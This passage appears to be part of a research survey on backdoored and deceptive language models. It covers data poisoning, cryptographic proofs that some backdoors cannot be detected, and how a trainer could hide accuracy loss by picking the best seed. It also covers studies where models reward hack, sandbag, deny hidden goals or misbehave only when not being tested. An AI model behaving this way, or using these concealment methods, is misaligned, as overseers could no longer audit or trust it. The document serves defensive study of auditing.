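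Most recent studies of backdoored language models have found small losses in accuracy or none. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.4% to 1.1% in three models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on an older version of that test matched or exceeded the original model's. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) planted a conditional behavior in three models and found only one significant drop across eight benchmarks, on a programming test in a model with 1 billion parameters.

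In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They also retested the clean model themselves, which shows how much a score can change without a backdoor.

| Benchmark | Clean model, published score | Clean model, retested | Backdoored model |
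|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 33.1% | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| ARC Easy | 68.6% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| LAMBADA | 68.9% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| LogiQA | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| PIQA | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| WinoGrande | 63.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

The largest loss was one point on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. But the clean model's published score on that test was 1.5 points lower than its retested score, so an auditor who relied on the published score would have concluded that the backdoored model was slightly better than the clean one.

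### Why larger models don't need more poison

Souly and colleagues' main finding was that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly depends on the size of the model or its training set. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

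Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

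Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%.

Manoj and Blum had partly anticipated this. In their theorem, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with the VC dimension, and therefore roughly with the number of parameters in a neural network. Souly and colleagues found no such growth, so these simple backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples than the number in the theorem.

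The experiment measures how much evidence a model needs to learn a behavior, not how much capacity the behavior uses. It does show that the model learned the backdoor even while learning from large amounts of clean text. For an auditor, this means that diluting the poison in a larger training set offers little protection.

The behaviors were very simple, and it is unknown whether complicated ones would need more examples as models grow. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened the backdoor in their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models by training them on 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English. Similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive the full safety training that companies give their models.

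### Why a real loss can go unnoticed

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that anyone with a set of test examples can detect a backdoor that lowers accuracy. This works only if they know what the accuracy should have been. Someone who downloads a model can measure its accuracy, but not that of the clean model the same trainer would otherwise have produced.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can be misleading. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples, with and without 100 poisoned ones, and tested it on 100 questions from each benchmark. The original model answered 95% of the ARC Easy questions correctly, the poisoned one 75%, and the one fine-tuned without poison only 50%. Scores fell partly because the fine-tuned models had learned to answer in free text and often failed to pick a letter. An auditor who compared the poisoned model only with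 the original might have blamed a backdoor for a loss that was even larger without poison.

Even two clean models trained the same way will score differently, because training starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. Allen-Zhu (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that, for models with 1.3 billion parameters, this randomness alone could change accuracy on a benchmark by 2% to 4%. Scores after fine-tuning can vary just as much. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on one language task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error from a 1,000-question test.

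Suppose that clean models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and that a backdoor lowers the average score by half a point. If an auditor knows both averages and sets the threshold halfway between them, the test catches about 60% of backdoored models and wrongly flags about 40% of clean ones. The difference between those rates, called the distinguishing advantage, is only about 0.2.

Averaging over many benchmarks makes the test much stronger. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation is about 0.25 points, so the same half-point loss would give an advantage of about 0.68. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but its three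 runs shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs would probably vary more.

A company auditing its own model could use this, because it knows the training recipe and may have results from similar runs. It might be able to estimate the noise without repeating the whole training, since *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that the variation between the last few saved versions of a single run closely tracks the variation caused by different starting weights or data orders. The company would still need a clean run to know the expected score.

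A dishonest trainer can also use the variation between seeds to hide a loss. If the trainer fine-tunes five backdoored models with different seeds and releases the best one, its score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the typical backdoored model's. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 point, that is a gain of about 1.2 points, which is more than the half point lost to the backdoor.

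## What the impossibility proofs take for granted

Each undetectability theorem assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard and that honest training works in a certain way. If both assumptions hold, no efficient test can find the backdoor, but either could be false. The first needs rechecking because, in October and November 2026, AI systems overturned two beliefs about which problems are hard.

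### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

| Result | Hardness assumption | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Unbroken, though some signature schemes in use may be weak |
| Fourier backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Finding short vectors in the hardest lattices is infeasible, even for quantum computers | Unbroken for generic lattices, weakened for some structured ones |
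| ReLU backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Planted clique | No polynomial-time algorithm known for cliques well below √n |
| Backdoor in pretrained classifiers (Choudhary and colleagues) | Sparse PCA | Supported by the planted clique conjecture |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) and undefendable circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Unbroken, but too slow to use |
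| Deep networks (Bogdanov and colleagues): the backdoor is hidden | None | Proved |
| Deep networks: only the trainer can find such close collisions | Lattice problems, as for the Fourier backdoor | As for the Fourier backdoor |

The table omits the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October, because none of these theorems relied on it. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. The algorithm that refuted it is faster than that but still much slower than polynomial time, and most of the theorems assume only that their problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

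Faster attacks can still force the trainer to use a larger key. Suppose, ignoring constants, that the best attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps. A trainer who wants detection to take an auditor 2^128 steps then needs n = 128. If the best attack takes 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, which is slightly subexponential, the key must grow to about 215. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial, the key must grow to about 2,500. The theorem holds in all three cases, but in the last two a key of size 128 is too small to hide the backdoor.

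### Signatures and one-way functions

The signature theorem requires only that some secure signature scheme exists, but a trainer has to pick a particular one, and some popular choices now look risky. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that in late October, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem behind many signatures. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but said that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, were not among them. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports one cryptographer's guess that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected, but stresses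 that this is an inference.

Breaking the signature scheme would give an auditor only limited help. The verification key is in the weights, so an auditor who could read them and forge signatures could create triggers and see what the backdoor does, but that auditor could already see the signature checker. An auditor with only black-box access doesn't have the verification key, so they couldn't use the forgery method.

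Hiding a backdoor from black-box auditors doesn't require any hardness assumption. With the simpler backdoor that checks for a secret pattern of random bits, a trillion queries against a 128-bit pattern have only about a 3 in 10^27 chance of a match. This holds even if one-way functions don't exist, because the number of queries limits the auditor. The signature adds non-replicability, which would be lost if someone broke the signature scheme.

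### Which lattices the proofs use

On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for certain structured lattices. As Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and generic lattices don't. The algorithm applies to module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, the family behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose members include cryptographers whom Anthropic briefed in advance, gives the running time as roughly

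n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree of the ring and k is the rank, or number of structured components. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) adds that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) likewise describes generic lattice problems as "apparently still standing".

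The backdoor proofs use generic lattices. The Fourier proof relies on worst-case hardness, which requires only some lattices to be hard, so an algorithm for a special family does not contradict it. The same is true of the assumption behind Bogdanov and colleagues' collisions. A signature checker built around ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard, would depend on structured lattices, but the trainer could switch to another scheme.

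The Fourier proof converts any efficient test for the backdoor, even one that runs on an ordinary computer, into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The proof therefore assumes that no fast quantum algorithm exists for generic lattices. Finding one would make that assumption false, even if nobody could build a machine to run it, but an auditor with an ordinary computer would still have no way to find the backdoor.

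Several other results from the past two years concern generic lattices, and none comes close to polynomial time:

- A quantum algorithm that Simon proposed in 2026 for a problem closely linked to generic lattices turned out to be slow. Bernstein (2026) points to a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry that its cost, allowing for its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9).
- Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves certain versions of Learning With Errors, the discrete relative of the CLWE problem, in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps. Even when n is a million, ln ln n is only about 2.6.
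- *Wagner’s algorithm provably runs in subexponential time for SIS∞* (2025) gives a similar kind of speedup for the Short Integer Solution problem. It is a close relative of the collision search, because a standard lattice hash function based on it differs from Bogdanov and colleagues' first layer only in using whole numbers and remainders.
- Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a derivation written largely by ChatGPT that applies the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to lattices. It lists extensions to unstructured problems, but the method would beat existing attacks only at astronomical sizes, if at all.

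One version of the deep-network theorem needs a stronger assumption than the rest. If the first layer compresses the whole input into a single number, the proof that outsiders can't find close collisions requires lattice problems to be *subexponentially* hard. This usually means that every algorithm needs at least 2^(n^δ) steps for some fixed δ above zero. Hu and Smart's algorithms are slower than that for any δ below 1, so they don't refute the assumption. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for generic lattices would refute it, but not the assumption for the ordinary version.

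Bogdanov and colleagues argued in July 2026 that these assumptions had survived years of scrutiny, and that neural networks had not broken any standardized cryptographic scheme and were not expected to. That scrutiny is still some evidence for the assumptions, but the discoveries since then make the forecast less convincing. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the methods behind the weaknesses they announced in December, so some auditors may have access to algorithms that a trainer doesn't know about.

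### Planted clique and obfuscation

The planted clique conjecture has weaker support than the lattice assumptions. For lattices, researchers have proved that solving typical instances would mean solving the hardest ones. The evidence for planted clique is mainly that decades of attempts have failed and that several broad families of algorithms provably can't succeed. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, review this evidence and report that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n. Their algorithms lower the constant in front of √n but don't reach the smaller cliques on which the backdoor proofs rely. They can find cliques of about 0.33√n nodes in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices, whereas the fastest earlier method needed cliques of about 0.61√n.

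However, planted clique was never as hard as lattice problems are thought to be. A random graph of n nodes almost never has a clique much larger than 2 log₂ n. An auditor with an ordinary computer can look for a slightly larger one by trying every group of that size, which takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)) steps. Aaronson thinks a quantum algorithm of comparable speed is enough reason to stop regarding the structured lattice problems as hard for quantum computers.

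Sparse PCA may be harder than planted clique, but the proof can't guarantee that. If someone found an efficient algorithm for Sparse PCA at the relevant settings, an auditor could use it directly to look for the direction with extra variance. That search would expose both the 2022 ReLU backdoor and Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation as well founded. The best-known constructions use pairings, a tool built from elliptic curves, so further progress on elliptic curves could weaken them too. If obfuscation failed, an auditor might be able to recover the hidden checker from the weights. Christiano and colleagues' proof that circuits can't be efficiently defended would also fail, although a different proof might exist.

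### What survives if every assumption falls

Even if all these problems were easy to solve, the total variation bound for deep networks would still hold, because its proof compares two probability distributions without assuming any limit on computing time. An auditor could then find input changes that work as well as the trainer's key, but an honestly trained network also has a huge number of them, so finding one would not by itself reveal a backdoor.

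The number is easy to estimate. Let q be the probability that a given vector of +1s and −1s gives a result close enough to zero in one row of the first-layer matrix. There are 2^n such vectors and m independent rows, so an honest matrix has on average

2^n × q^m

keys. In the earlier example with n = 10,000 and m = 100, a trainer could choose the required closeness so that q is 2^−99. The average is then 2^100, or about 10^30 keys. An auditor who listed them all would have no way to tell whether the trainer had planted one of them.

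Only the total number of keys carries information, because planting favors matrices with more keys. Counting them would hardly help, since the squared-norm test already comes close to the best possible advantage without searching for any.

If anyone could find equally close collisions, the trainer would lose exclusive use of the backdoor, the backdoor's strength would be at most 1, and attackers could manipulate honest networks in the same way. For a buyer worried about collisions, that would be worse than a backdoor whose key only one company holds.

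Some limits on auditors need no hardness assumption. Nobody can detect a changed answer in Christiano and colleagues' list of coin tosses, however much computing time they have, and Pichler and colleagues' result on universal detectors doesn't involve computing time either.

The other white-box guarantees may not last, because an auditor can keep a copy of the weights and test them again when better algorithms appear. A trainer who relies on computational undetectability must therefore bet that nobody will find an algorithm that detects the hidden behavior. Better algorithms would not help an auditor if the network were statistically undetectable.

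### Who draws the random numbers

In the Fourier, ReLU and deep-network constructions, the trainer cheats only when drawing random weights. The proofs therefore assume that the trainer draws these weights in private and that nobody can check where they came from.

The trainer has the advantage of choosing the key first. In the deep-network construction, picking a key z and then drawing a matrix A to fit it takes hardly longer than honest sampling. But anyone who is given A and has to find z must solve the problem that the theorem assumes is hard.

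If someone else supplied A, the assumption that keeps outsiders from finding close collisions would keep the trainer from finding them too. An auditor who knows that the trainer didn't choose the draws, perhaps because they came from a public source of randomness, can therefore rule out this backdoor without testing the network. If the assumption later failed, the trainer could search A for a key, but so could anyone else.

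Controlling the random draws does not protect against a signature checker written into the weights or against poisoned training data, because neither depends on biasing those draws.

### Which clean networks the auditor compares with

An auditor may have good reason to use a reference distribution other than the one in the theorem.

The deep-network theorem assumes, for example, that honest first layers contain true normal draws. In practice, software usually starts from a short number called a seed and computes all the "random" draws from it by a fixed procedure. If the seed has 32 bits, a given program can produce at most about 4.3 billion different first layers of a given shape, and a backdoored layer will almost certainly not be one of them. The total variation distance between the distribution of backdoored layers and the distribution of these seeded layers is therefore close to 1, even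 though the theorem is correct for true normal draws.

An auditor who knew the software and its settings could try every 32-bit seed to see whether one reproduced the layer. A match would make planting very unlikely, because the trainer could only have chosen among layers that the software produces anyway. If no seed matched, the trainer might have tampered with the layer, or might simply have used a different program or a hardware source of randomness. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit seeds, so if the software used those, the auditor would probably need the trainer to reveal the seed.

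An unusual design, such as obfuscation or the noise that Choudhary and colleagues add, can also itself be evidence of a backdoor. Suppose that 1% of the networks in a repository have a backdoor, and that all of these have noise added to their weights, as do 0.1% of the clean networks. A network with added noise then has about a 91% chance of containing a backdoor. The theorem only rules out distinguishing backdoored noisy networks from clean noisy ones, so an auditor could still learn this from the presence of noise.

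This evidence weakens as the design becomes more common among honest developers. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their constraints have precedents. Developers use random compression to reduce the number of parameters, and they make networks more robust by limiting how much layers can stretch distances. But training usually changes the first layer, so a frozen random one would still stand out in many settings. Bogdanov and colleagues expect their result to extend to other kinds of random matrix, though they have proved it only for matrices with normally distributed entries.

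### Whether the theorems apply at real sizes

An asymptotic result can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is at a particular size. Anthropic's lattice algorithm is a major asymptotic improvement, yet CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of NIST's lattice standards. This can also be a problem for a trainer trying to hide a backdoor, since a problem that becomes infeasible at large sizes may be easy at the backdoor's actual size.

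The sparse Fourier backdoor is especially vulnerable because, in the earlier example with a million inputs, its security depends on a CLWE problem in only 100 dimensions. The smallest version of ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based standard for exchanging encryption keys, uses 512. The two problems differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but 100 is small for lattice cryptography. An auditor could try existing lattice algorithms on a network like this instead of accepting that detection is infeasible. A larger key would make the search harder, but the trainer would then have to change more of the input.

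The proofs also lose some security at each step. Bogdanov and colleagues show that if an outsider can find close collisions in backdoored networks with probability p, the same method finds them in honest networks with probability at least about p². So if a trainer knows that no feasible attack on honest networks succeeds more than once in a trillion attempts, the proof guarantees only that feasible attacks on the backdoored network succeed no more than about once in a million. This loss doesn't matter asymptotically, but a trainer choosing a key size has to allow for it.

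In graphs the size of real layers, there may be almost no range of clique sizes for which planted clique is hard. The conjecture concerns cliques larger than about 2 log₂ n, which exhaustive search can detect, but much smaller than √n, where efficient algorithms begin to work. For 512 nodes, the width of the ResNet-18 layer that Choudhary and colleagues altered, these limits are 18 and about 23. For a million nodes, they are about 40 and 1,000. The proof's translation from cliques to network weights changes the exact numbers, but at a width of 512 the conjecture is little reason for a trainer to expect a backdoor to stay hidden.

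## Whether dispositions a model learns resemble backdoors someone plants

The impossibility proofs concern a trainer who picks a secret and builds the network around it. A deceptive disposition would instead emerge from ordinary training without anyone planting it, and the people who ran that training might be the ones searching for it. The more closely the two problems resemble each other, the more these people can learn from research on backdoors.

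### ARC's analogy

ARC studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system could work out what its training rewards and perform well by that standard unless there are clues that it has left the training environment. ARC calls an input with these clues, such as a real opportunity to misbehave, a defection trigger.

| Backdoor | Deceptive disposition |
|---|---|
| Original network | Model that behaves well everywhere |
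| Backdoored network | Model that behaves well except when it has a real opportunity |
| Trigger | Signs of a real opportunity |
| Trainer who plants the backdoor | The training process |

ARC treats training as the attacker, although training has no intentions. An attacker without constraints always wins the detection game, so the analogy only helps if something limits what training can produce. The training data does this, because training would correct a model that often misbehaved on training inputs. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and trains on a billion examples. A condition that held in one example in a million would come up about a thousand times, so to escape correction it would have to hold in fewer than about one in a billion. In ARC's game, an auditor with unlimited computing power wins when the altered answers are rare enough relative to the number of parameters. In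 principle, such an auditor might therefore catch any disposition that appears rarely enough to survive training.

ARC doubts that this result carries over to deceptive models. The trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. The auditor's winning method also trains new models on the suspect model's outputs, and a new model could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Other ways of pushing a model toward a more normal function could fail too, because they might favor goal-directed strategies, including deceptive ones, as deeper and more general than the alternatives.

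The training data also imposes a weaker limit than it appears to, because training corrects only the misbehavior that its scoring detects. When a model learns to reward hack, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, training reinforces the misbehavior no matter how often it occurs.

### Why a learned disposition might be easier to find

Nobody holds a secret key to a learned disposition. The undetectable backdoors need a cryptographic check or weights sampled to fit a secret, and nothing in ordinary training favors either. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a learned disposition to be hidden, though they don't show that it will be detectable.

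The missing key also puts the auditor at a disadvantage, because no one can be persuaded or forced to reveal it. ARC suggests that observing a model's whole training could partly make up for this, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives some support. Misalignment scores rose when models began to reward hack, but not in runs that never learned to. A developer with records like these would know which runs to examine and would have others to compare them with. But the researchers already knew to measure reward hacking.

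Another argument is that a model has to compute the condition from its input, so its activations must contain information about whether the condition holds. This is also true of planted backdoors, including the signature checker. It also helps detection only while the condition holds, as an experiment in *Telling FIBS* shows. The researchers trained a model to steer questions about graphics chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer, and to deny having this goal. For free-tier users, they trained it to behave like the original model. Their probe separated false denials to enterprise customers from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 99.7%. At a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, it caught 94% of the false denials. When free-tier users asked about the same goal, it flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than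 its false alarm rate.

The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe worked correctly, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free-tier user would still have missed the behavior.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that the successes of lie-detecting probes, including those on the sleeper agents, all depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. A model that misbehaved while believing it was doing right might show no such conflict. This matters less for a deceptive disposition, which by definition involves concealment, than for other harmful conditional behaviors.

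Training that penalizes visible misbehavior can have an effect similar to deliberate concealment, even though ordinary training does not aim at it, by removing the misbehavior only from the situations where it was visible.

### Conditional misalignment after safety training

The best example comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the study examined models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline and had become misaligned in other ways too. The researchers then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some evaluations where the models worked as AI agents.

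Nobody chose to make the misalignment appear on agentic tasks but not in chats, and someone who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the safety training had worked. This is the closest known case to a backdoor that training produced by itself. However, it does not show that the models were distinguishing tests from real opportunities. The misalignment may have survived on agentic tasks because the safety training covered only chats. Agentic tasks are also common, so an auditor who tried them would have found the problem without knowing any trigger.

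Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern with other data by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was instructed to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3%.

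Further training on harmless conversations removed most of the misaligned behavior. After 10,000 examples, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when given the Python instructions. This was about ten times the rate without them, but still so rare that an auditor using the right instructions would need roughly 730 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer.

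Another method, inoculation prompting, trains the model on examples with an added instruction that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable, so that the model will not repeat the behavior without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the instruction often became a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it rarely or never did so when the instruction was absent, but did so almost every time when it was present.

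These experiments are small, and researchers chose the harmful examples in all of them. Conditional misalignment was weaker when a model trained on its own responses, or on responses that included reasoning, as it would in reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore don't show how often conditional misalignment arises in the training of commercial models.

### Why a learned disposition might be harder to find

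Many of the best detectors compare the suspect model with a clean copy. A developer normally keeps earlier versions of its own model, but if a disposition developed gradually, an earlier version may already contain part of it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They gave small language models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military topics. Some models learned the quirk in separate fine-tuning at the end. For others, the researchers worked it into the data for an ordinary post-training stage, which is closer to how an unplanned behavior would arise. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a given quirk about equally often.

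One tool Szablewski and colleagues used was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, and 10.8% of the time for models that had learned the quirk during ordinary post-training. These tests compared each model with the version it came from. The tools generally did worse without a reference model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real models have no natural reference.

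This suggests that planted behaviors make auditing look too easy, but other evidence suggests they can make it look too hard. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 models from the same collection using the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into the words they would predict. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models whose general knowledge had suffered less from fine-tuning (correlation 0.76). Crude fine-tuning can therefore obscure a behavior by damaging the rest of the model. The two studies emphasize different tools, and 19 models are few, so it is unclear which effect would dominate in a large model that acquired a disposition by itself.

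A learned disposition may also have no fixed trigger or output, so a scanner that looks for a phrase that makes every answer the same would find nothing. Even short triggers can be hard to guess. In the Hitler experiment, even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought out the persona at a substantial rate. But a behavior that responds to many loosely related inputs is easier to set off by accident than one that needs an exact phrase. The lack of a fixed trigger is therefore a greater problem for tools that reconstruct triggers than for an auditor who tests the model in many situations.

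The hardest condition for an auditor to reproduce would be a judgement such as "I am not being tested." The auditor has to create a situation that the model takes to be real, rather than just add a phrase to the prompt. If the attempt fails, the result looks just like a clean model's. Outside the audit, though, the condition would be common, so a model that misbehaved whenever it judged that nobody was testing it would leave evidence in the records of its ordinary use. To stay hidden there as well, it would have to wait for rarer opportunities or misbehave in ways that nobody noticed.

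### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a well-known game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model was trained to please reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams searching for the objective found it. One successful technique was inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, which requires access to the model's activations.

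A later game included clean models, and the auditors did much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation. A red team fine-tuned five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of auditors had up to 160 hours of work to decide which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations.

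The blue team classified one model correctly. It accused all three benign models of sandbagging and missed one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than expected from guessing. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved benign models, so improvement did not prove a model had been sandbagging.

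The two games measured different things. The teams in the 2025 game by Marks and colleagues had no clean models to accuse by mistake, so their success is little evidence about false alarms. In the game by Taylor and colleagues, a red team was trying to defeat the auditors, but nobody is trying to do that when a disposition arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect for this reason, especially if the model reasoned about it in writing. It might also be harder to detect if the model adapted its behavior to the auditor's methods. With so few models and only one blue team, their game can't show how often auditors fail.

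To test on a larger scale, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the versions learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers further trained all 56 not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

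| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of what the model writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many responses whose opening words the agent's tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

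The three best tools need no access to activations. Tools that do use activations helped the agent somewhat on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors.

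One of the behaviors was clearly conditional, with the model giving only positive feedback to users who seemed to be researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model, and no tool that read activations helped. But when the models wrote the user's messages, they wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the condition in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The method works because the model reproduces its training data, as in the Microsoft scanner. If a disposition emerged from rewards, the training data might contain no demonstrations of it for the model to reproduce.

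Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behavior emerged more diffusely. The agent also knew that every model had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often it would raise false alarms on clean models.

### Tests of whether the tools transfer

Few studies have tested tools built on planted behaviors against behaviors that researchers did not plant, and none seems to have tested them on a deceptive disposition that arose on its own. Some studies partly address this gap.

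Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that a prompt asks a model to tell with lies that a model learned in fine-tuning. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behavior. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.50.

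| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning does not explain the whole drop. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce one of the same hidden behaviors, a secret belief about the user's gender, the first and last detectors in the table also did badly. Those two apparently could not reliably detect that kind of lie, whatever its origin. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

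Better probes recovered much of the loss. *Telling FIBS* used its much larger training set to probe seven kinds of model from the same study and the Bird Labs model. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight. It was lowest, at 63%, for a model that deliberately did badly in mathematics, but rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the behavior. A simple measure of how strongly the model leaned toward admitting a lie had a median of 91.3% without a probe, against 90.8% for the probe, so these figures don't show that the probe found something otherwise inaccessible.

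A probe can also give misleading results when a model learns deception through rewards. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded a model for telling a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, to an ally and giving the opposite answer to a rival. The trained model deceived the rival every time. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with the ally scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, almost exactly backwards. With an ally, the true bit always matches the rewarded answer, so the probe could have learned either one. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly, so an auditor who saw only the first probe's score might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth.

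The second probe needed examples of deception with the true answers attached, which an auditor looking for an unknown disposition would not have. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it from there. The model learned from rewards, but Jayabahu designed those rewards to produce deception.

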